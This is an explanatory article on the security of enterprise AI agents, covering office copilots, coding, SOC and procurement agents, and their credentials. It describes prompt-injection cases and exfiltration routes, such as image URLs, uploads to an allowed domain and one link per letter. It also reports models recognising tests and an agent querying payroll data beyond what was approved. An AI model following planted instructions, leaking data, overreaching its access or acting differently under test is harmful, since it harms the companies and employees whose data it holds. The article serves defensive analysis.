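# Security of AI copilots, AI software developers, AI SOC assistants and procurement agents that use an organisation's credentials

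## What are these assistants, and whose credentials do they act with?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can look things up and take actions as well as write text. Companies now run agents inside their own systems. Office copilots answer questions from a company's mail, files and chats. Coding assistants write software and sometimes release it. Other agents sort security alerts, or compare suppliers and place orders. To do this work, they all need credentials, such as passwords, keys, tokens or accounts that the company's systems recognise. A company that installs an assistant therefore also decides, sometimes without realising it, whose credentials the assistant will use.

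The choice of credentials largely determines how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. An agent with an intern's access can leak what an intern can read, while an agent with access to the release system can ship bad code to every customer. Securing these assistants is therefore mostly a matter of access control, the long-standing practice of deciding who may do what on a computer system. The new part is that the program holding the credentials chooses its next step by processing text, much of it written by strangers.

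### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee types into the office copilot: "Summarise what we agreed with this supplier."

The language model inside the copilot only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, which Microsoft calls the orchestration layer in *What are agent identities*, sends it the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, a search across mail and documents) and fills in the inputs, such as the supplier's name. The orchestration layer then reads the tool call and sends a request to the mail service.

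The mail service has to check whose mail the assistant may search. An assistant with the employee's password could do everything the employee can do until somebody changed it. Most office systems instead use a token, a string of characters that the company's sign-in service issues after the employee signs in and that usually expires before long. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail without sending it. Under OAuth, the common standard for this, the employee (or an administrator, for the whole company) must first give consent by accepting a screen that lists the access the application requests.

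The orchestration layer attaches the token to the search. The mail service then checks that the token is genuine and still valid, that its scopes cover reading mail, and that the employee may open these particular messages. If all three checks pass, it returns the messages. It cannot check whether the search is related to what the employee asked for. Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that authorisation systems decide one request at a time whether an account may perform a particular action on a particular resource.

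The orchestration layer then adds the text of the messages to the model's input. The contract may be in an attachment, and someone may have changed the delivery date later in a chat, so the model produces another tool call. The cycle repeats until the model has enough to write the summary or the software reaches a stopping rule. By then the model's input contains both the employee's question and emails that the supplier wrote. If one of those emails contains a planted instruction, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

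Not every service works with short-lived tokens. Many accept an API key, a long string that identifies a program or customer and typically works until somebody cancels it. Programs that run unattended, such as a nightly backup, commonly have a service account, which belongs to the software and not to an employee. API keys and many tokens are bearer secrets, a term from *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for safer agent sign-in. Anyone who holds a bearer secret can use it from any machine for anything it permits.

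### Delegated access, agent identities and ambient credentials

The copilot in the example uses delegated access, which means it acts as a particular user. In Microsoft's version, the employee signs in to the application, the application passes the employee's token to the agent service, and the service exchanges it for a new token that carries both the agent's identity and the employee's permissions. According to Microsoft, the agent can then access only what the employee is already allowed to open and has consented to let it use. When the consent is broad, the employee's own permissions are the only real limit.

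Logs generally record delegated actions under the employee's name. Microsoft classes the sign-ins behind them as "non-interactive", meaning that a program signs in for the user in the background without the user authenticating again. Newer records also have a field for the type of agent, but an agent's sign-ins may appear in any of Microsoft's four sign-in logs because agents can sign in either for a user or in their own right. Where a service doesn't record the agent type, an investigator cannot easily tell a message the employee sent from one the assistant sent. If the agent misbehaves, the company can lose whatever that employee could have lost, within the scopes of the token, which may be little for a new hire but could include the payroll and the board papers for a finance director.

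With an agent identity, by contrast, the agent has its own account, and an administrator grants permissions to that account. The agent uses its own credential to get a token from the sign-in service and works without any user present. This suits jobs such as watching network logs overnight, one of Microsoft's examples. The log is also clearer. For example, one of Microsoft's own agents reviews an organisation's sign-in policies, and the system records every query it makes as an AI agent's.

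Through an agent identity, a company can lose whatever the administrator gave that identity access to, no matter who is using the agent. Narrow access protects the company even when the chief executive uses the agent, while broad access lets users reach things they couldn't reach themselves. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that serves all of a company's developers with one set of enterprise credentials. A developer with no access to a code repository can ask the agent for its contents, and so can a thief who has taken over that developer's account. Much the same happens when an agent runs with the rights of the employee who built it. Sharing credentials between agents adds another weakness. In Microsoft's design, a parent object called the blueprint holds the credentials for a family of agents, and according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID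 from a Security Perspective* (2026), a thief who obtains them may gain a hold over every agent in the family.

Ambient credentials are those an assistant can use because they are already on the machine where it runs, although nobody gave them to it for its task. A developer's computer holds keys for the code host, the cloud provider and the package registry (the public store from which other programmers install software). The keys are kept in files or in environment variables, which are settings that every program on the machine can read, so a coding assistant running there can read them too. When the assistant uses a key, the service logs the action under the developer's name or the key's. Ganesan lists services' inability to distinguish the agent's actions from the human's among the recurring failures in five incidents from 2025 and 2026. The possible damage extends to everything that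 the secrets on the machine permit, for as long as each one stays valid, and a stolen copy can be used from anywhere.

This seems to be normal for agent tooling. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Another survey that Ganesan cites found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them still worked.

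Goel ran a small test of an agent in such surroundings. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, and had five tools, including a command line. In all ten runs of one scenario, it accessed secrets in its environment variables. Goel had built that scenario around untrusted commands, so the result shows that nothing prevented access, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work. A milder scenario may be more informative. The task needed only the tools for reading and writing files, but the agent used the command line in four of ten runs.

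### The four kinds of assistant and how many people use them

Real deployments mix these arrangements. For example, a coding assistant may hold a properly delegated sign-in to the code host and also find a cloud key in a forgotten file. Each kind of assistant still has a typical pattern.

| Category | What it reads | Which credentials it usually holds | What it can change | What is most exposed |
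|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilots in office software | Mail, documents, chats, meeting notes | The employee's delegated access | Drafts, documents, messages, calendar entries | Confidential files that too many employees can open |
| AI software developers | Code, bug reports, documentation, logs of software builds | Ambient keys and tokens on the developer's computer; in the build system, that system's secrets | Code, published packages, cloud resources, releases | The secrets themselves, and the software that customers install |
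| Security and operations assistants | Alerts, logs, reported emails, tickets | Service accounts, often with broad reading rights | Tickets, detection rules, user accounts; they can cut computers off from the network | Sensitive records in the logs, and the company's ability to notice an attack |
| Procurement agents | Quotes, contracts, invoices, spending records | An account or role in the purchasing or finance system | Purchase requests, orders, supplier records, payments | Money, and the prices and terms agreed with suppliers |

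The main count for copilots comes from the seller. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July 2026 that customers were paying for over 30 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Six months earlier the figure was 15 million among 450 million commercial subscribers, as Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. If the number of subscribers has hardly changed, about one in fifteen now has a paid seat. These figures count seats bought, and some of those seats are surely unused.

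By either of two surveys, coding assistants reach a far larger share of their intended users than copilots do, and they are also the kind of assistant that most often works among ambient credentials. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Anthropic's Claude Code led with 39%, ahead of GitHub Copilot with 21%. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of all respondents and 40% of developers used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% of respondents the year before. JetBrains makes programming tools and Stack Overflow runs a question-and-answer site for programmers. They surveyed different groups a month or more apart, so the gap of nearly thirty points in daily use does little to show which figure is right. Microsoft, which owns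 GitHub, provides a measure that doesn't depend on survey answers. Its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that agents open more than a third of all pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub.

Estimates of AI use in security work depend heavily on which tools are counted. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, a category that covers much more than agents. This includes 36% of respondents who used the tools in a defined workflow and 43% who used them without one. Agents that investigate across several security products are much rarer. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026) puts them at 1% to 5% of the market, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing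 security products, according to figures reproduced by Dropzone AI, a vendor of such agents.

Procurement is mostly at the pilot stage. In a study by The Hackett Group (2026), a consultancy, 43% of procurement organisations were actively pursuing AI deployment and 12% reported deploying it on a large scale. The study also reports that 56% are deploying agentic AI, but that figure includes pilots. Sixty-nine percent get their AI through their existing purchasing platform, which suggests that the platform's roles and approval rules often determine what the agent may do. People still hold most of the authority to spend. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, which draws on more than 200 buyers and technology leaders, distinguishes agents that only recommend, agents that act once a person approves the significant decisions, and agents that act alone within set boundaries. It finds that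 a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026) describes a similar split, in which agents extract contract terms and route low-risk purchase requests, while people award the contracts and handle expensive exceptions.

### Why the same permissions carry more risk, and what has not changed

If an agent gets exactly the permissions of the person it replaces, it may not be obvious why it needs special treatment. The employee could already read the supplier's emails, and the developer already had the keys.

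Part of the difference is what the agent reads. Bug reports, web pages, invoices and incoming mail all come from other people, and Ganesan points out that an agent can treat any of this text as a command. Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but they can usually distinguish a supplier's message from their boss's instruction, whereas a model receives both as text in one input. Ganesan adds that coding agents start other programs, and the agents' own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do.

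Agents also work quickly and nobody checks each step, so an agent that misunderstands a task can repeat the error across hundreds of records before anyone looks. A person who misunderstands a task might send one wrong email, which a colleague may well catch.

Companies have always had files that too many people could open, but the damage stayed small because hardly anyone went looking. A person gives up after a few folders, while an agent can run another search with almost no effort, so it ends up using permissions that previously existed only on paper. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes an unnamed large financial firm whose "AI analyst" queried HR and payroll data during a phishing investigation to gather full context on an employee. The account's permissions allowed this, but nobody had approved that use of the data. The cause was a vague prompt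 and broad access, not an attacker or a malfunction. A human analyst with the same account would probably not have opened the payroll data, out of habit or a sense of what was proper, and permissions in most companies depend on that kind of restraint.

The comparison assumes equal permissions, but a company doesn't have to make them equal. An agent can do its job with far less access than an employee needs over a year. Its tool calls also pass through software that can record or refuse them, which doesn't happen when a person reads a document. A company can therefore build an agent that is safer than the employee, but this takes work. Patel says that a pilot project usually gets a broad role "just for testing", and six months later the same account is still live and the team depends on it.

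Patel thinks the problem is the latest form of one that security teams know from shared administrator accounts and over-powered scripts. Goel likewise traces many of the risks to excess permissions and inherited credentials, with no novel vulnerability involved. Goel's analysis excludes software flaws from the start, which partly explains that conclusion, but the incidents in Ganesan's list mostly fit it. For remedies, Tallam returns to principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the 1970s, among them least privilege (an account gets only the permissions its task needs) and complete mediation (the system checks every access to every object). In May 2026, six security agencies from five countries treated AI security as part of cyber security in their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the American agency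 among them, announced "new cybersecurity risks", but the first on its list, privilege escalation, is decades old.

Tallam accepts the old principles but thinks existing systems fall short. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and, later in the same session, to email someone outside the company. Each request passes its check, but together they can amount to a leak, and a system that judges every request separately has no record connecting them. Existing systems also tend to keep only one name per request, usually the most recent caller, even when an employee instructed one agent, which instructed another, which called a tool. Microsoft makes the narrower complaint that accounts designed for people or long-lived applications do not suit agents that may exist for minutes. NIST, the American standards agency, has begun its own work with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the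 Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Tallam supports the proposed replacement with a working core of its policy engine, but not yet with a trial on live agents. The criticism of existing systems still looks sound, because it follows from how permission checks work.

Tallam also calls every agent that acts for a chain of people and programs a potential confused deputy. The term dates from the 1980s and describes a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Least privilege limits the authority that can be misused but does not prevent the trick, which for a language model may take only a sentence in an email.

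## How can a stranger's text make an assistant misuse its access?

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. The attacker needs no password, and every system involved may be working as its makers intended. In 2025, researchers showed that an email can be enough with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Clinejection, an attack on a software project's build system, began with a bug report. SOC assistants could be attacked in the same way because they read logs that outsiders can write to.

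### Instructions and data in one stream

When the employee asks the copilot to summarise what the company agreed with a supplier, the model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software maker's standing instructions come first, then the employee's question, then the supplier's emails. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the standing instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything that arrives through a tool. Because the model learns this priority from training, it applies it correctly most of the time but not always, unlike a mail service, which refuses every expired access token.

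Language models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from, according to Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data that guarantees they won't follow instructions contained in it.

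Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work, because ordinary tasks depend on such instructions. A coding assistant has to follow a package's installation guide, and a procurement agent has to pay an invoice to the account printed on it. The model therefore has to infer which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker tries to write one that looks like part of the task.

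Willison also complains that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a chatbot to produce something its maker forbids. Those who do tend to treat prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it actually harms the user and anyone else whose data or accounts the agent can reach.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to save statistics on how people used the programming language, so staff gave it permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, where the company's billing records were stored.

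One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write there, destroying the billing information.

Hardy could not trace the mistake to any line of the program. The code that wrote the output was correct when written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Making the compiler refuse sensitive file names would mean changing it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the customer who started it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

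Tymshare first added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the right to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The trick then fails because a customer with no rights over the billing file cannot hand over a capability for it.

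An office copilot can be in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a finance director's assistant reads the supplier's email, which contains a hidden sentence directing it to find the salary spreadsheet and include the contents in a web address. The model outputs a tool call for the spreadsheet, and the orchestration layer attaches the director's token, as it does for every call. The file service runs the same three checks as the mail service did, and the token rightly passes them all. The request comes from an authorised account, and nothing in it shows that the idea came from the supplier. The log records the finance director, or the director's assistant, opening a file that the director opens every month.

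The parallel with Tymshare's compiler is not exact. Tymshare's customer had an account, while the supplier has none. The compiler had two authorities and used the wrong one, but a copilot with delegated access has only the director's, and its mistake is to treat the supplier's words as the director's. Letting it choose between authorities therefore wouldn't help, though capabilities still would. If the orchestration layer gave the agent a reference to this supplier's folder and to nothing else, the agent couldn't open the spreadsheet even if it followed the planted sentence.

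Some attacks do not need an unusual request. Tallam described a leak in which an agent reads a confidential file and then emails an outsider. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) classes this as a confused-deputy problem that arises from the combination of actions, because no single permission forbids the result.

### Willison's three conditions

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it entirely.

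The supplier copilot fails the test if it can search the whole mailbox and display web images in its answers. The mailbox meets two of the conditions because its contents are private and anyone can write to it. Images meet the third because they can be used to send data out. The employee's browser requests each image from a web address, and a planted instruction can get the model to put private data in an address on the attacker's web server. The data then appears in that server's log without the employee clicking on anything.

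Now suppose the same copilot searches the same mailbox but answers in plain text, without links or images, and has no tool for sending mail or opening web pages. A planted instruction can still distort the summary, perhaps with the wrong delivery date, and the employee may act on it. But the salary spreadsheet stays inside the company, so this configuration prevents theft even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

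The third condition is hard to remove because almost any contact with an outside system can carry data. Willison (2026) collects cases in which data could still get out despite a vendor's restrictions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to a list of approved domains. Anthropic's own service was on the list, so the security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to an account there that the attacker controlled. The restriction applied to the domain, regardless of whose account received the files. In July 2026, Willison reported a gap that Ayush Paul had found in the web tool of the ordinary Claude chat. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and the order in which the model followed them spelled out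 the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

The test also covers only theft. A procurement agent that reads invoices and can make payments does harm if it follows a planted change of bank details, and an agent that can delete files needs no outside connection to do so. In these cases, text from a stranger and the power to act on it are enough. For agents that change things, a better third condition is the power to do something the company cannot easily undo.

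Muruaga's experiments test the worst case, in which the model never resists an attack. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test harness itself inserts the attacker's call, and software outside the model decides whether to allow it. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks with attacks built in, data theft succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without this software, depending on the domain. A rule against certain combinations of actions in one session reduced that to zero in all four domains. Destruction and manipulation required another check, which compares each action with the task declared at the start. It reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

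Across 949 AgentDojo pairings of a task with an attack, the protection reduced the agent's usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Its guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if somebody has listed every combination to forbid.

### How often models follow planted instructions

AI companies now measure how well their models resist prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026), which reviewed one card for engineering teams, report figures from Anthropic. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's. The only result from an outside tester is in Willison's collection. All of these tests date from May to August 2026, so they cover predecessors of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini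 4.

| Model | Test and attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser agent in 129 environments; attacker adapts | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding agent; attacker adapts, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (July) | Claude Code in auto mode; 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic, 720 attempts | None | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic |
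| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Instructions hidden in content that the agent processes | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% | OpenAI |

The last row covers direct attacks, which OpenAI defines as a user's attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The row above covers hidden instructions, which are the threat to a company whose assistant reads outside text, and they worked about 75 times as often as direct attacks. TechRepublic points out that the percentage for hidden instructions covers attempts in OpenAI's test environments and is not the probability of a real breach.

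Newer models seem to resist prompt injection better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a review of Anthropic's September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also notes an improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4-thinking on OpenAI's test of attacks the company already knew about, scoring 0.963 against 0.998, where higher is better.

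A low attack success rate may also reflect a weak attacker. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Real attackers can build automated tools too, so results from a fixed list of known attacks are weak evidence of how well an assistant would resist a determined opponent.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra likewise showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, tests will overstate the resistance a company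 actually gets.

### Why small rates add up

Attackers can send as many emails as they like. If each planted message has a 1% chance of success and an attacker sends 200, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. If each message has only a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 18%.

The calculation treats the messages as independent, which can overstate the risk from repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

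Attempts on the same target share a model, tools and safeguards, among other things. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every company faces a 1% risk from each message, or that one company in a hundred falls to every message and the others to none. In the second case, there is only a 1% chance that any of 200 messages to a randomly chosen company succeeds. As long as each company's rate stays fixed and the rates average 1%, the chance of at least one success in 200 messages is at most 87%.

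But an attacker who learns from failures can raise the success rate, and then even 87% may be too low. Assuming independence also ignores how successes cluster. A 1% rate means an average of two successes per 200 messages, whether they are scattered or come all at once. If a whole company uses the same assistant, a message that works on one employee's assistant may well work on everyone's.

Trajectory Labs recorded no successes in 720 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 200 independent messages would produce at least one success more than half the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 720 attempts are too few to establish that, especially since they averaged ten per scenario and so were probably not independent.

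### Can better models solve it?

Some people at Anthropic think the problem is close to solved, at least for coding assistants. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have titled the announcement of the Trajectory Labs result "defeating the lethal trifecta". The fall in attack success rates gives this view some support. Without safeguards, the success rate per attempt against Anthropic's browser agents fell from 50.7% with Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% with Opus 4.8, and to 5.9% with Mythos Preview. Fixed rules can also make assistants less useful. A rule that blocks outside email once an agent has read a confidential contract will also stop an employee from sending that contract to the company's lawyer. Telling a legitimate email from a leak takes judgement, and better models have better judgement.

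Willison would like to believe Anthropic but wants independent confirmation first. He argues that in application security, stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, since an attacker will look for the other 1%. Muruaga goes further and argues that the consequences of injection depend on what the agent has authority to do. An agent without a tool for outside communication cannot leak documents through one, whatever text it reads. Rashidi (2026) similarly argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, that an attacker who controls the model gains nothing if the system around it refuses the action. Rashidi adds that even a perfectly aligned model can do damage when nothing constrains it.

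OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Its Lockdown Mode, which reached users in June 2026, restricts the outgoing network requests that could carry stolen data, but is not designed to keep planted instructions away from the model. Willison approves because the restriction follows fixed rules that no text can override, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect reliably against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says the mode is not meant for everyone because it removes some functionality.

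Safeguards built into the system can fail too, as the flaws in Claude Cowork and Claude's web tool showed. One study in Rashidi's survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. But a company can inspect a rule, fix it and know that the fix will keep working, which it cannot do with a model's judgement. It also has no good way to measure how well its own assistant would resist attackers it hasn't encountered.

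Much of the disagreement stems from what the assistant can access. Better models reduce how often an attack works, while limits on access and actions determine how much damage a successful one can do. An attack success rate of 0.4% may be tolerable for an agent that could leak a meeting agenda, but hardly for one that has the credentials to publish a software release.

In Willison's example, a software package comes with instructions to run a second package before the tests, and the second package steals whatever data it can find. The model may not detect anything suspicious because it routinely follows setup steps like this. A rule against installing packages would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from doing its work. Willison concludes that agents should run where they have no data or tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeds.

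## What company data can an office copilot expose, and to whom?

Willison's advice to keep agents away from valuable data doesn't work for an office copilot, because its job is to search the company's mail and files. What it can expose depends on what the search returns and on who can influence the question or see the answer. Employees may see information they weren't meant to have. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders with no account can also obtain company data by sending an email. Most of the public evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose workings Microsoft documents in some detail.

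### How Microsoft 365 Copilot finds an answer

Copilot searches an index that Microsoft builds in advance, rather than reading through the company's files for each question. According to Microsoft, a company-wide index covers text-based files in SharePoint, the part of Microsoft 365 where teams keep documents on shared internal sites. Another index, personal to each user, covers that person's mailbox and the documents they write, comment on or share. Besides keywords, the index uses vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for the email in which a colleague praised a supplier's design work can therefore find a message that says "amazed" but not "praise".

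When the employee asks what the company agreed with a supplier, the Office application sends the question to Copilot. Copilot looks for relevant material in the index and through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's mail, files, chats and calendars. It adds what it finds to the question and sends both to the language model. The model returns a draft, and Copilot queries Graph and the index again before passing the answer to the application.

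The copilot searches a company-wide index of files from many departments, but a permission filter limits the results to files the person asking can already open. The filter is ordinary software and does not rely on the model's judgement. If an employee can't open the payroll file, its contents never reach the model, so no wording of the question can extract them.

Microsoft builds the index automatically, and administrators can't turn it off, although they can exclude individual SharePoint sites. Each day, Microsoft adds new documents from sites that two or more people can open. So if a manager saves a draft reorganisation plan to a site that the whole company can read, any colleague with a Copilot licence may be able to find it the next day by asking a loosely related question.

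### How a correct filter still exposes files

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) compares a TikTok sketch from December 2026 with what security researchers report. In the sketch, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many real cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so Bargury has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft, which sells Copilot, also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce it.

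Staff can gain access to confidential files without any malfunction. For example, someone might open a project's SharePoint site to all staff to avoid handling access requests, and years later a manager who has forgotten the setting might save a confidential draft there. Group membership can also become outdated. A group of six people working on an acquisition may still include all six after four of them have changed jobs, so those four can also open each new file shared with the group.

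Old sharing links are a smaller danger through Copilot than sites open to everyone, whose files it can show to all staff. Many companies let staff create a link that works for everyone in the organisation. According to Microsoft's documentation, such a link does not add the file to the company-wide index, but only to the personal index of each user who opens the link. If somebody posted a link to a salary spreadsheet in a chat in 2022, the spreadsheet can therefore appear in Copilot's answers for the people who clicked on the link, who may no longer remember doing so. The link would not make it appear for colleagues who never opened it.

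Tony Redmond, who has long written guides for Microsoft 365 administrators, writes in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (2026) that when Copilot launched in 2023, companies had years of "digital debris" and unmanaged permissions, and relied on obscurity for security. He says the cleanup tools are much better now. Two surveys suggest that many companies haven't used them.

Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 76% of these organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data, while 43% had first completed a thorough review of permissions. Of the organisations surveyed, 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restriction, 33% had files shared with "Everyone",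 and 47% named content without an owner as a key concern.

ShareGate, which sells governance tools, ran two surveys of nearly 1,800 IT professionals and leaders in nine countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 77% of organisations had at least one governance incident in the past year. Of those, 26% had sensitive content reach the wrong people, or about one organisation in five overall. In addition, 29% of respondents said that Copilot or another AI tool had surfaced sensitive internal data that it should not have been able to reach.

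Both firms profit when companies worry about permissions, and some of their figures are less alarming than they look. An open site may hold nothing more sensitive than the staff handbook. Syskit's figure of 90% for organisations that have had an incident linked to excessive access or misconfiguration includes those that only suspect one. The confirmed figure is 39%. ShareGate's sample also seems to lean towards heavy users of Copilot, since 56% of its organisations reported a full deployment, while only about one in fifteen Microsoft 365 subscribers has a paid Copilot seat. However, a full deployment may mean a few hundred licences at a company of thousands.

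The surveys may also undercount leaks. Sixty-five percent of ShareGate's respondents said teams learn of incidents only afterwards, through quarterly audits or user complaints, and an employee who finds a colleague's salary has little reason to report it. Answers in which respondents admit their own shortcomings are probably the most reliable. In Syskit's survey, 83% said they always knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

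*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, another vendor, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment because it might expose confidential data. This is consistent with the other surveys, since companies that delayed a deployment may have gone ahead later.

### The label fault of early 2026

Companies can restrict Copilot beyond the permission filter. They attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to files and emails, then write a data loss prevention policy, which sets how Microsoft's software handles items with a given label. Such a policy can stop Copilot from summarising labelled items, even for people who are allowed to open them.

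In early 2026 that rule stopped working for part of the mailbox. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the fault was first noticed on 21 January. Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although their employers had policies to prevent it. Microsoft blamed an error in its code. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that the inbox was unaffected, but notes that sent messages presumably include the rest of the thread, and so could contain incoming mail that users had replied to. Microsoft began to release a fix in early February. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* says that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

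Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That appears to be true, because the permission filter kept working and the emails were the users' own. The fault didn't reveal employees' secrets to their colleagues, so it was much less serious than a site left open to the whole company.

The label policy also protects against other dangers, though. A summary is new text that an employee may paste into a document with a wider audience, and an instruction planted by an outsider could use anything in the model's input. A company that had labelled its merger correspondence to keep it away from Copilot lacked this protection for its drafts and sent mail for at least two weeks, and none of its settings would have revealed the gap.

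### Agents that answer with somebody else's access

The copilots described so far search with the access of the person asking. Companies also build their own agents, often with tools that need little or no programming, and share them among employees. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents of this kind, according to Microsoft data that John cites. These agents may search with the access of whoever built them.

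Suppose an HR manager builds an agent to answer questions about parental leave, connects it to the HR department's site with her own sign-in and shares it with the whole company. When an employee asks how many weeks of leave he gets, the agent searches the file service with the manager's token. The file service checks that the manager may open the HR files and returns the leave policy. If the employee then asks about salary bands in his team, the file service makes the same check and returns those too. The agent's requests don't identify the employee, so the file service's log may show only that the manager opened a file on her own department's site.

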